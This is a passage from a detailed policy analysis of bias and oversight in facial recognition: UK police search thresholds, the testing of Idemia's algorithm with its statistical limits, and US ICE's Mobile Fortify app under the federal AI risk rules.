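The police had a serious argument for withdrawing the higher threshold. They treat a match as a lead that officers must check before acting, so they can tolerate some wrong candidates if the search also produces the right ones. According to the documents that Wilding and Boffey quote, the higher threshold had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and forces complained that a "once effective tactic" now gave results of little benefit. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a minister said that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches.

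The laboratory's results partly support this. A threshold of 0.9 loses 159 of every 1,000 correct matches for Black men even with good photographs, and the losses are probably larger with blurred security camera images. Some of those lost matches might have led police to people who had committed rape or murder.

But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't measure how many good leads the police lost. At 25,000 searches a month, it means about 10,500 fewer searches a month gave officers anyone to follow up. The higher threshold did great damage to investigations if 9,000 of those searches would have shown the right person, but mostly saved officers from checking strangers if only 500 would have. Forces could have estimated how many good leads they lost by repeating searches from solved cases, where they already knew the offender, at both thresholds.

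Pete Fussey, who had criticised the Met's claims about its live cameras, told Wilding and Boffey that the police's reasoning raised the question of whether facial recognition is useful only if people accept racial and gender bias. He called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and doubted that it would survive a legal challenge.

Several of the local officials who oversee police forces objected to the secrecy as well as the bias. In a statement for their association, the APCC (2025), they complained that people had known about the failures for some time without telling the affected communities. They wrote that police had used the technology "without adequate safeguards in place", and that the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design".

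The reversal is hard to defend on this evidence. The NPCC could have tried an intermediate threshold, or allowed the lower one only for serious crimes, since a force might reasonably accept more wrong candidates in a murder inquiry than in a shoplifting case. Going back to the old threshold restored the old risk, and the police added no new safeguard at the time to offset it.

### Human review as the remaining safeguard

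After the reversal, people in the database depended on a trained operator and then an investigating officer to catch the software's mistakes. The Home Office says these safeguards "have always been in place" and reduce the risk of police investigating the wrong person.

They probably do, but equally good review for everyone wouldn't remove the difference between groups. Suppose officers reject 95% of false matches, whatever the person's race or sex. At a threshold of 0.8, 1,000 searches for Black women who aren't in the database would then lead to about 5 wrong suspects, and 1,000 searches for white women to about 0.05. Everyone would be much safer, but the ratio would still be about a hundred to one. If officers were worse at distinguishing between strangers who belong to minority groups, the ratio would increase.

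Lowering the threshold also gave the reviewers four times as many searches to check, because the share of searches with a possible match rose from 14% to 56%. These checks are hard because the software picks out the strangers who look most like the suspect.

Both stages of review failed in the case of Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer. *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, by Wilding and Booth, describes his arrest. In early 2026, police handcuffed him at his home in Southampton over a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he said he had never visited. Choudhury has a beard, and he said the man in the security footage was clean-shaven and looked about 18. He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but officers took him into custody and held him for almost ten hours.

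Thames Valley Police denied that the arrest was unlawful, saying that the investigating officers had visually assessed the match themselves after the software returned it. This is hardly reassuring, because that assessment is the safeguard against false matches. The force has around 40 trained "super-recognisers", who are unusually good at recognising faces. Neville, who trains them, told the New Statesman (2026) that nobody had consulted them before the arrest.

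The force admitted to Choudhury that bias in the software might have contributed to his arrest. But an officer told him the case didn't need to be raised as a lesson for the organisation, because a review of facial recognition was already under way. One arrest isn't enough to tell how often review fails, and a force can't find out unless it passes on such cases.

Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. He now has a second custody photograph, which the software could also wrongly match to a suspect. Deleting the photographs of people police never charged would protect them from false matches at any threshold, without making the software worse at finding convicted offenders.

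### What the inspectors found

The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. The inspectorate published its report on 11 November 2026. It covers searches of recorded images by police forces and the National Crime Agency, but not live cameras.

The inspectors' most serious finding is that some investigators didn't know that a match was "intelligence rather than evidence" and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, quotes this and several other findings. Some investigators didn't do enough to corroborate a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the result so heavily that they took inappropriate action. Some users submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, which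 made the results less reliable. Forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

A small proportion of cases can still be a lot of people. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a page by a company that sells face comparison software, reports the inspectorate's count of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. That is about 216,000 searches for officers to review. If they relied too heavily on the software in one in every 1,000 of these, that would be over 200 cases a year. The 74% is also well above the 14% that police got with the higher threshold in 2024, which suggests that forces haven't returned to that threshold, though the two figures may not cover the same searches.

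The inspectors also found that police don't always log their use of the software, according to CaraComp, so someone could become a suspect without any record of why. This weakens the police's earlier point that forces had reported no wrongful arrests. A force can't report that a search led to a wrongful arrest if nobody recorded the search, and the person arrested may never learn about it. The ICO's audits of five forces also found lower compliance with data protection rules for searches of recorded images than for live cameras, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

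Ben Russell, the NPCC's lead on facial recognition, responded that police remained committed to using the technology responsibly. He welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its "exciting possibilities". Inspector Kathryn Stone called for a clearer legal framework and stronger national standards. She wants forces to be able to show that they manage the risk of bias and that humans still make the decisions.

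Choudhury's arrest illustrates why it isn't enough to show that a human made the decision. Forces also need to know how often their reviewers accept the wrong person, and whether this differs between groups. The National Physical Laboratory could measure this using searches it has already run. Trained operators would review lists from searches that returned only wrong candidates, mixed with lists that include the right person, so that they couldn't do well by rejecting everyone. The laboratory would then count how many wrong candidates they accepted from each group. Adding blurred stills from security cameras would make the test more like the operators' real work.

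## The replacement police algorithm: what a test with no errors can show

The Home Office plans to replace the biased search software with an algorithm from the French company Idemia. In November 2026 the Home Office called the algorithm "proven to be highly accurate and without bias" and said police forces could start rolling it out in 2027. In the laboratory test behind this claim, the algorithm made no errors for any group over a range of thresholds. This result is strong evidence that the algorithm is better than the old software. But the test was too small to prove that it is unbiased, especially when searching a database about a hundred times larger than the one used in the test.

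### The test

The Home Office chose Idemia in an open competition where the accuracy of the bidders' algorithms was a criterion. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) then repeated the old software's test on Idemia's algorithm, with the same 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images.

When the right person was in the database, their photograph always came first, with a score of at least 3,981. When the volunteer was absent, no stranger scored above 3,051. Any threshold between those two scores therefore separates right matches from wrong ones perfectly, and the laboratory suggests 3,500 as an example. Differences between groups appear only at much lower or higher thresholds:

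| Group | People tested | False positive rate at 2,010 | False positive rate at 3,500 | Right person found at 3,500 | Right person found at 7,727 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 5.9% | 0% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Asian men | 45 | 6.7% | 0% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Black women | 60 | 9.1% | 0% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Black men | 51 | 3.6% | 0% | 100% | 95.3% |
| White women | 82 | 3.2% | 0% | 100% | 94.3% |
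| White men | 86 | 3.8% | 0% | 100% | 96.0% |

The old software had no threshold like this, since the setting that removed its false matches also made it miss about 8% of the people who were in the database. The laboratory used the same volunteers for both products, so the comparison is good evidence that switching to Idemia would reduce the risk.

One weakness is that the laboratory found the error-free range by looking at the results. A threshold of 3,052 is bound to produce no false positives in a test where the highest wrong score was 3,051, but new volunteers might well produce one of 3,100. A threshold of 3,500 leaves a wider margin. Choosing the threshold with one set of people and testing it on another would be safer still.

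### How high the error rate could still be

If the true false positive rate for Black women at 3,500 were 5%, and the laboratory searched once for each of 60 Black women, it would still have a 4.6% chance of seeing no errors (0.95 to the power of 60). More generally, if a test finds no errors among n independent people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This limit is about 5% for 60 people and 0.1% for 3,000. It is 6.4% for the 45 Asian men and about 12% for the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity.

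The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who weren't in the database, but these weren't independent tests, because there were almost ten per volunteer. If a volunteer looks like a stranger in the database, most of her photographs will probably match that stranger, and if she doesn't, probably none will. We would learn almost nothing about anybody else from even 3,000 photographs of one person. Putting 3,914 into the rule instead would therefore give an unjustified limit of 0.08%.

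The laboratory's own margins of error can be used to estimate how much the extra photographs help. At a threshold of 2,010, the rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. The laboratory ran roughly 590 searches for this group, but about 160 independent searches would give the same precision. Putting 160 into the rule gives a limit of about 2%. This figure is rough because errors may cluster differently at higher thresholds and the volunteers were mostly extras from acting agencies, not a random sample of the people police search for.

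These limits are the highest rates that fit the results, and the true rate is probably far lower. The overall false positive rate fell from 10% at a threshold of 1,860 to 1% at 2,343. If it kept falling tenfold every 483 points, it would be about 0.004% at 3,500, or one search in 25,000. Under the same pattern, the highest wrong score in 3,914 searches would be around 3,100, close to the 3,051 that the laboratory saw. The extrapolation fits the data fairly well, but it extends well beyond them and averages over all groups.

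### Finding no difference and showing equality

The government's description of these results became bolder over time. In December 2025 the Home Office wrote that there were settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance". In March 2026 a minister told MPs that the algorithm "can be used at settings with no statistically significant bias", according to Parallel Parliament. By November the Home Office was using the phrase "without bias", with no mention of settings or statistical significance.

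A difference is not statistically significant if chance could fairly easily have produced it between groups with the same true rate. In a small test, chance can produce large differences. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. But the laboratory's comparison of all six groups gave p = 0.068, just missing the usual limit of 0.05, so it doesn't count the difference as significant. Going by its standard errors, the true gap between Black and white women could be anywhere from about 1 to 11 points. (Even this range probably exaggerates the gap a little, since it compares the two groups that turned out to be furthest apart.)

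The National Physical Laboratory has used the same wording about other products. Its *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports that differences between groups at two of its thresholds "were not statistically significant".

To show that two groups have nearly the same error rate, the laboratory would need an equivalence test, which puts the burden of proof on whoever claims equality:

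1. Before the test, somebody chooses the largest gap that would be acceptable, such as one percentage point.
2. The tester assumes that the true gap is at least that large.
3. The tester measures both groups and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap, which allows a 5% risk of error in each direction.
4. The groups count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the acceptable gap.

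A small test gives a wide interval and fails, so a company that wants to pass has to recruit more people, whereas with an ordinary significance test it would be more likely to pass if it recruited fewer.

If a test of 300 people in each of two groups produces no errors, both true error rates are below about 1%, so the gap between them must be below one percentage point. The laboratory had only 45 to 86 people in each of its six main groups. If we count people rather than photographs, its results can't show that the error rates of any two groups are within one point of each other. Showing that they are within 0.1 points would take about 3,000 people per group, or 18,000 volunteers for all six.

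Demanding that many volunteers for every product would be unreasonable, but a laboratory can use existing photographs instead, as NIST does. The extra precision is worth the effort because small error rates become large ones when the database is big enough.

### A database a hundred times larger

The police database holds about 19 million images, and its size could affect the false positive rate. The formula for that rate is 1 − (1 − f)^N, where N is the number of images and f is the chance of a false match in one comparison. If f is one in 100 million, about 0.2% of searches for people who aren't in the database return a false match when it has 180,000 images, and about 17% do when it has 19 million. At the 0.2% rate, a tester who searched once for each of 60 people would have about a 90% chance of seeing no errors.

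The same formula can scale up the rates from the laboratory's test:

| Basis for the rate | Rate with 180,000 images | Rate with 19 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from lower thresholds | 0.004% | 0.4% |
| Upper limit if all 3,914 searches were independent | 0.08% | 8% |
| Upper limit if only the 401 people count | 0.7% | 55% |

If 10,000 searches a month are for people who aren't in the database, the first row means about 40 searches with false matches a month, and the last row means about 5,500. The first figure is much more likely, but this test can't show how far it is from the true number.

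The formula assumes that every comparison is independent and has the same chance of a false match, which isn't true of every product. NIST explains that some products adjust each score in light of the other faces in the database, and others search an index instead of comparing the probe image with every photograph. If Idemia's algorithm is one whose false positive rate stays flat as the database grows, the figures in the last column of the table are far too high. A second picture of the same stranger also adds less risk than a picture of someone new, and the 180,000 images in the test came from about 116,000 people. On the other hand, a larger database is more likely to contain a close relative of the person in the probe image.

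The mix of people in the database matters as well. False matches mostly occur within a demographic group, so the risk in a search for a Black woman depends mainly on how many Black women are in the database. The laboratory used about 30,000 images from each of six groups. If the police database has the same mix as arrests, it contains about 13 million images of white men and 190,000 of Black women. Suppose the chance of a false match in one comparison is one in 100 million between two white men and one in 10 million between two Black women, and ignore matches between groups. These would be the false positive rates:

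| | Laboratory database | Police database |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.03% | 12% |
| Black women | 0.3% | 1.9% |

In the laboratory, Black women would have ten times the false positive rate of white men, but in the police database white men would have about six times the rate of Black women. An algorithm that looks fair in a balanced database can therefore be unfair in a real one, and a bias that looks serious in the laboratory can shrink or reverse. The algorithm in this example would still be worse at telling Black women apart, which would matter a lot if police searched a database with more of them.

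The Home Office could largely settle this by running the volunteers' photographs against the real police database, without showing the results to investigators. Any match would be false unless the database held a custody photograph of that volunteer. NIST similarly recommends running many searches offline on the system that will be used. The test wouldn't require new volunteers, though the Home Office would have to check that the existing volunteers' consent covers it. It would measure the effect of database size directly, whatever method Idemia's software uses.

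### Differences in the American tests

NIST's tests of demographic differences are far larger. For one-to-many search, NIST uses 858,098 probe images of about 654,000 people and a database of 727,975 border photographs. It has no direct data on ethnicity, so it compares eight groups, women and men from each of four regions of birth. In slides updated in December 2025, NIST concludes that the leading algorithms are very accurate but generally make more errors for some groups than for others. False positives are more common for Asian and African faces, for women, and for the old and very young, with some exceptions.

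The size of the gap varies greatly between products. NIST estimates how often each algorithm would falsely match two people from the same group, after allowing for the number of photographs of that group in the database. This rate is about 60 times as high for West African women as for East European women with one algorithm, and about 4 times as high with another. The Home Office's results for Idemia are therefore quite plausible, since some developers have clearly reduced these differences. Singal reports that disparities persisted in NIST's verification results in September 2026, but this doesn't mean every product has them to the same degree.

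Broad groups can also hide large differences. In NIST's results for one verification algorithm, two women over 65 born in Nigeria falsely match about once in 72 comparisons, and two men aged 20 to 35 born in Poland about once in 16,000. The British test couldn't detect a problem like this. About a quarter of its volunteers were 42 or older, so if Black women had the same age mix, only around 15 of them were in that age range, and even fewer were over 65. With no errors among 15 people, the true rate could still be as high as 18%.

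NIST's results are also limited as evidence about British policing. Its probe images in this test are high-quality application photographs, and it uses country of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity. NIST warns that its search results don't generalise to databases with a different mix of people.

IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its algorithm had achieved top performance in NIST's latest one-to-many benchmark. This is encouraging, but the police need results for the version they install, at the threshold they use.

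NIST sensibly recommends setting the threshold according to the group with the highest false positive rate, so that even this group's rate stays within the limit.

### Poor photographs

The volunteers' photographs were much better than many of the pictures police submit. Every face was in focus and fully visible, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and staff retook smartphone photographs that were blurred or showed closed eyes. A security camera may capture only a small, blurred face from above, and police can't retake the picture. The volunteers could wear sunglasses and sunhats in some photographs, which made those searches somewhat harder.

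Poor pictures usually lower the score of the right person. A suspect who would score 5,000 with a good photograph might score 2,500 with a blurred one, and a search with a threshold of 3,500 would then miss him. The National Physical Laboratory acknowledges that police may have to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images. If police lowered it to 2,010 to find more suspects, they would return to a setting at which 9.1% of searches for Black women returned a false match, even in the small database with good photographs.

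The description "without bias" applies to the new algorithm at certain settings, and the police haven't committed to using them. The Home Office says it will base its recommended settings on this test and other evidence, and that the police can change them later. Police chiefs have changed settings before, lowering the old software's threshold when searches returned too few possible matches.

How blur affects each group is hard to predict. NIST says that poor image quality may increase or reduce differences in false positives, depending on the algorithm. The effect of poor quality on misses is clearer, since cameras often underexpose darker skin, which can make a correct match harder to find. As the threshold rose in the British test, the algorithm began to miss Black women before any other group. Blurred photographs lower the scores of correct matches, so they might have a similar effect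 at a fixed threshold.

The evidence is better for another possible use, in which an officer photographs someone in the street and immediately searches for a match. The officer can take a second picture if the first is blurred, so the test photographs resemble the ones police would use. But a false match would affect the person standing in front of the officer. The Home Office says there is no national tool for this yet.

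### People the test leaves out

The laboratory reports results by sex, age and three ethnic groups, which it chose because they are the largest in the population and in arrest records. This is a reasonable use of a limited budget, but it produces less evidence about smaller groups, even if their risk is higher. The laboratory gives no separate results for the 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity, or for East Asian women, for whom NIST found one of its largest gaps.

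The Home Office says the testing was designed to help identify any effect on protected characteristics, "in particular race, age and gender". Disability is also a protected characteristic, but the test gives no error rates for disabled people. Some conditions change the shape of the face or make it hard to keep still for a photograph. Software might more often mistake people with these conditions for one another, or fail to recognise them. A general test with 401 volunteers would include very few of them, so the laboratory would have to recruit them specially.

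The laboratory also excluded comparisons between two volunteers who were identical twins. Their scores were as high as those for two pictures of the same person, so a threshold of 3,500 probably wouldn't have separated them. Excluding them makes sense when estimating an average, because few people have an identical twin. But for someone whose twin commits a burglary, a false match is close to certain. Better software may never solve this, and the remedy is to make investigators check for a twin before they arrest anyone.

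### Who decides whether it is good enough

The Home Office's November announcement included a plan for a new law on police facial recognition. Any technology the police use would have to be "rigorously and independently tested" for bias by age, gender or race. A new watchdog would advise on standards and monitor compliance, and in extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The plan also includes a legally binding code of practice for police and a separate one for businesses such as shops.

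These plans followed a consultation that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* (2025) reported that the watchdog's powers, as first proposed, could include setting standards for scientific validity. The Home Office's final response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), says the new body will take over and expand the work of existing regulators and will have the power to enforce standards.

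A duty to test for bias would be an improvement. The Court of Appeal had to infer such a duty from general equality law in the South Wales case, and a specific rule would make it harder for forces to argue that they didn't need a test. But the announcement doesn't say how many people a test must include, how large the database must be or what difference between groups is acceptable. Unless the law or the code sets these requirements, a force could comply by testing 60 people per group on excellent photographs and reporting no significant difference. The announcement's list of characteristics also omits disability.

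William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but found that they lacked detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will determine the "efficacy and acceptability" of each use of the technology and whether the new body will have enough resources.

Several organisations now share this decision. The Home Office chose Idemia, commissioned the test and announced the result. The laboratory applied its own fairness criteria, and a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces. None of them has published a maximum false positive rate for the group most at risk.

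The watchdog seems the best choice to set that limit, because it wouldn't be buying the software or using it to solve crimes. The police would still have to explain how many suspects they would miss at each threshold, and the people most likely to be wrongly matched should also have a say. A limit written into law could soon be out of date because the algorithms improve quickly. The code of practice would be a better place for it, since the watchdog could ask for a revision as evidence accumulates. But the government intends to write the code itself and only consult the watchdog, so the Home Office could end up setting the limit for a product it has already called unbiased.

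If police forces start using Idemia's algorithm early in 2027, they may well do so before any specific legal duty to test it for bias applies. The UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) listed a Police Reform Bill in May, and a minister confirmed that month that the bill would contain the new framework, according to Parallel Parliament. On 17 November, Webster was still waiting for the government to lay the bill before Parliament.

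The police can still collect better evidence before then. In March 2026 the minister said the police would test the new service in operation and an evaluation would inform decisions about rolling it out. If the Home Office published that evaluation with the threshold, the database size and the error rates for each group on real police images, outsiders could judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

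## Mobile Fortify: a US immigration app used before its impact assessment was finished

The Home Office had Idemia's algorithm tested by a laboratory before giving it to police forces. By contrast, US immigration agents began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify in May 2025 to identify people from photographs of their faces, before the app's testing and impact assessment were finished. Federal policy requires an agency to complete both before deploying such a system, but Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reported in January 2026 that it had completed neither.

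ICE arrests and deports people inside the United States. It is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), as is Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which guards the borders and runs the matching software the app uses.

### What the federal rule requires

The policy is memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which OMB's director sent to federal agencies on 3 April 2025. Its full definition of high-impact AI covers any output that is a principal basis for a decision with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on interests such as civil rights, privacy, health, public safety, or access to jobs, housing, credit and government services.

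The memo also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Mobile Fortify falls into at least two: biometric identification in law enforcement and one-to-many identification in publicly accessible spaces. Others cover risk assessments of foreign nationals who want to enter or stay in the country, and decisions about whether someone keeps a government benefit.

For every high-impact use, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

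1. Test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks.
2. Complete an impact assessment before deployment.
3. Monitor the system for adverse impacts, including possible violations of privacy and civil rights.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
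7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following these practices. If a use didn't comply, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it.

Mobile Fortify went live at ICE on 20 May 2025, less than seven weeks after the memo. Vought requires an impact assessment "before deploying any high-impact AI use case", and a test that ends after deployment doesn't count as pre-deployment testing. ICE could argue that it had until the following April to finish the paperwork, but the stricter reading seems right for a new system like this one. The year's grace makes sense for systems that agencies were already using, which they could hardly have assessed in advance.

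### Unequal effects that an agency can't fix

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a memo from the Biden administration. The two differ in what an agency must do if it can't fix a system that works worse for some groups. Suppose an agency's face search returns ten times as many false matches for Black women as for white men, and the supplier can't reduce the difference.

Under Young's memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the agency would have had to check, in a real-world context, whether the system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and mitigate any disparity that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If it couldn't adequately mitigate the risk of unlawful discrimination, it would have had to stop using the system for its decisions.

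The 2025 memo does not separately require agencies to compare groups. An agency's impact assessment must describe any measures it plans against expected harms "such as unlawful discrimination", and the agency must stop using the AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible". The agency in the example might therefore still have to stop. But it could avoid learning about the problem, because the memo does not explicitly require it to measure false matches by race and sex. South Wales Police lost in court for failing to find out whether its own system had this kind of problem.

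The 2024 rule explicitly required an agency to stop using an AI system only because of the risk of unlawful discrimination. If a disparity was harmful but lawful, the agency had to mitigate it, and whether it then had to stop depended on a vaguer requirement that risks stay within "an acceptable level".

### What the app does

An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app sends the photograph to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which CBP had used mainly at ports of entry. If the service finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints. The app compares these with IDENT, the US government's largest biometric database, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. The app can also read identity documents.

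NEC, which also supplied South Wales Police, provides the face matching. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reports that the app searches millions of records from passport photographs, visas, criminal justice databases and other sources. Agents receive possible matches with names, dates of birth and other details. An NEC algorithm made few errors at high thresholds in the British test of live cameras, but that is weak evidence of this app's accuracy because CBP may use another version, another threshold and a much larger database.

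ICE doesn't let people decline a scan, and agents may scan anyone regardless of citizenship. The government keeps the photographs for 15 years even if they match nobody. In a leaked email, ICE told its officers to use the app on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know". That includes anyone an agent happens to stop, so the group at risk is much wider than the people ICE is looking for.

A reporter saw agents use Mobile Fortify in Lake Worth, Florida, in July 2025, according to MEAWW's *ICE turns to Border Patrol's mobile facial recognition tech*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article. A state trooper had stopped two men from Guatemala, and the app showed that one had received a notice to appear in court. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) write in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that agents also used the app in early 2026 throughout an operation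 in Minnesota that led to an estimated 4,000 arrests.

By February 2026, agents had used the app in the field about 100,000 times, according to a WIRED report summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Even a low error rate matters at that scale. If half of the scans were of people who weren't in the databases, and 0.5% of those scans returned a false match, the app would have given agents the wrong name about 250 times. The real number could be much lower or higher, because neither agency's inventory entry includes an error rate.

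### Two entries for one app

Federal agencies have to publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. DHS posted its inventory in late January 2026, with separate Mobile Fortify entries for ICE and CBP:

| | ICE | CBP |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Deployed, high-impact | Deployed, high-impact |
| Matching models | Did not train, test or evaluate them | Owns and operates them |
| Monitoring for adverse impacts | Still developing protocols | Sufficient protocols in place |

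Eight months after agents began scanning people, ICE hadn't completed any of the seven practices. DHS's *Mobile Fortify* entry for ICE lists testing, the impact assessment, the independent review, the fail-safe, the appeal process and user feedback as "in-progress". MeriTalk reported that ICE was also still working on operator training. In the entry, ICE wrote only that it would identify potential impacts during the impact assessment.

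ICE reported only one approval, an authorisation to operate, which federal agencies require for information systems in general. Under Vought's memo, this authorisation is separate from accepting the risk of an AI use.

ICE explained that it doesn't own the models or interact directly with them, and that the app "simply displays the results". It referred readers to CBP's entry for details of the models. The two agencies don't both need to run the same laboratory test, but the memo requires an agency that can't see inside a model to test it in another way, for example by sending it queries and observing the results.

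ICE could have done this fairly cheaply by having its agents photograph a few hundred volunteers on the street, some in the databases and some not, and count the wrong names for each group. This would also have tested how the app performs in street conditions. CBP's experience at airports can't show that, because a traveller at a passport desk stands still in good light and faces the camera.

CBP's monitoring can't fully replace ICE's either. CBP can see which photographs come in and which records go back, but ICE's agents decide whether to detain someone after a match, and a wrongful detention would show up mainly in ICE's files. If ICE doesn't pass these cases on, even quite good CBP protocols could miss the most serious harm.

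The privacy review was also incomplete. Officials completed a privacy threshold analysis, a short screening document used to decide whether a system needs a full privacy impact assessment. DHS treated this as enough, although under its own policy an app that collects biometric data and locations should get the full assessment, as Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper-thin oversight* points out. WIRED reported that the department approved the app after dismantling its centralised privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on face recognition.

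### Errors, objections and the department's defence

The clearest known error comes from Oregon. In 2025 a federal agent testified in court that two scans of the same handcuffed woman had returned two different names, so at least one was wrong. We can't infer from one case how often this happens, and most people who are wrongly matched have no way of finding out what the agent saw.

In a coalition letter, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and other groups objected that agents can apparently treat a Mobile Fortify match as a definitive determination of someone's immigration status, even if other evidence contradicts it. If that is right, an agent could believe a wrong match over a US citizen's birth certificate. Human review would then be a much weaker safeguard than in British police searches, where officers are at least supposed to treat a match as a lead.

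EPIC (2025) and its partners also argued that misidentifications are virtually guaranteed because ICE takes poor photographs in the field and mainly scans people of colour. Some errors are close to certain with this many scans, but the argument doesn't establish a high error rate. If ICE mostly scans people of colour, most false matches will affect them even if the algorithm is unbiased. Gurmu and colleagues add that the uneven consequences for Black migrants often go unscrutinised.

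The department's main defence is that the app helps agents. In the inventory, ICE says it makes identification faster and more efficient, and the Wall Street Journal's account includes the claim that it reduces mistakes. The app could well reduce mistakes in some cases. Without it, an agent has to rely on a name that several people share, a document that might be forged, or a guess. A correct match could get a citizen released in a minute. But to show that the app reduces mistakes overall, ICE would have to count both the wrongful detentions it prevents and the ones it causes. When 404 Media asked about the technology in October 2025, DHS replied that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods".

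Democratic lawmakers objected well before the inventory came out. In September 2025 nine senators urged ICE to stop using the app, warning that such technology is often inaccurate, particularly for people of colour. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats called the app unproven and complained that ICE had deployed it "while still in beta", meaning before developers considered it finished. In January 2026 Senators Mark Warner and Tim Kaine asked the department's inspector general to investigate its technology purchases. Biometric Update reported that Senate Democrats have introduced a bill to bar ICE and CBP from using face recognition.

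Illinois and Chicago have sued DHS over the app, according to Just Futures Law (2026), a legal group that works with immigrants. They can't win just by showing that ICE skipped an impact assessment. M-25-21 governs only agencies' own conduct and "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so they have to show a breach of some other law.

### What happened after the deadline

Several agencies, including the Labor Department, the State Department and NASA, met the 3 April 2026 deadline, according to FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*. DHS was among the agencies that posted no update and didn't answer questions. FedScoop named Mobile Fortify as one of the most controversial high-impact systems the department was still using.

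DHS finally posted an updated inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS had filled in most of the missing information about safeguards for its high-impact systems. Mobile Fortify isn't among the tools FedScoop lists as retired or downgraded. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, asked what had happened between April and July with the systems whose safeguards DHS hadn't previously reported.

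If ICE completed all seven practices by the 3 April deadline, it complied but took months to report it. If it finished later and agents kept using the app in the meantime, it broke the rule. The inventory makes it hard to tell which happened, since agencies mostly pick their answers from a list of standard options. Even a truthful answer of "complete" wouldn't show what a test measured or how the app performed for Black women.

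Meanwhile, DHS was planning to give face recognition to many more officers. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that more than a thousand local agencies could get an app that checks immigration status. These agencies have agreements with ICE that let their officers enforce immigration law. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, describes the plan as an expansion of ICE's surveillance. According to Biometric Update, the app is probably Mobile Fortify under another name, and it is unclear how ICE would train the officers or whether anyone could challenge a wrong match.

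Such an expansion probably calls for a new assessment. Vought defines a "significant modification" to include significant changes in the context or scope in which an agency uses its AI, and each impact assessment must specify what reassessment will follow such a change. A county sheriff's deputy who scans a driver at a traffic stop works in a very different setting from an ICE team looking for a particular person.

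### Reclassification, pilots and waivers

An agency that doesn't want to complete the seven practices can switch the system off, but it has other options, such as deciding that the system isn't high-impact. An official documents the reasons for that decision and notifies the agency's chief AI officer, who must give the reasons to OMB only if OMB asks. The agency should also publish a summary.

DHS has used this option often. In January 2026 it listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps ICE officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that ELITE's outputs were only address data and not a principal basis for decisions.

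That reasoning is weaker than it looks, because an address can determine whose door agents knock on, even if they decide what to do next without the software. But almost any office tool contributes something to a decision, and a definition that covered all of them would create so much paperwork that the dangerous systems would be hard to pick out. A sensible test would be whether agents would probably have acted differently without the output. An address they couldn't otherwise have found meets that test.

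The practice predates the current memo. Under the Biden administration's rules, DHS needed extra safeguards for uses including face recognition and risk assessments of individuals, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. But Young's memo let an agency's chief AI officer decide, after a documented risk assessment, that a particular system didn't need them. Just Security criticised the department for deciding that ICE's tools for translating and extracting information from phones didn't affect rights because a human reviewed the output. That excuse should no longer work, because under M-25-21 a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

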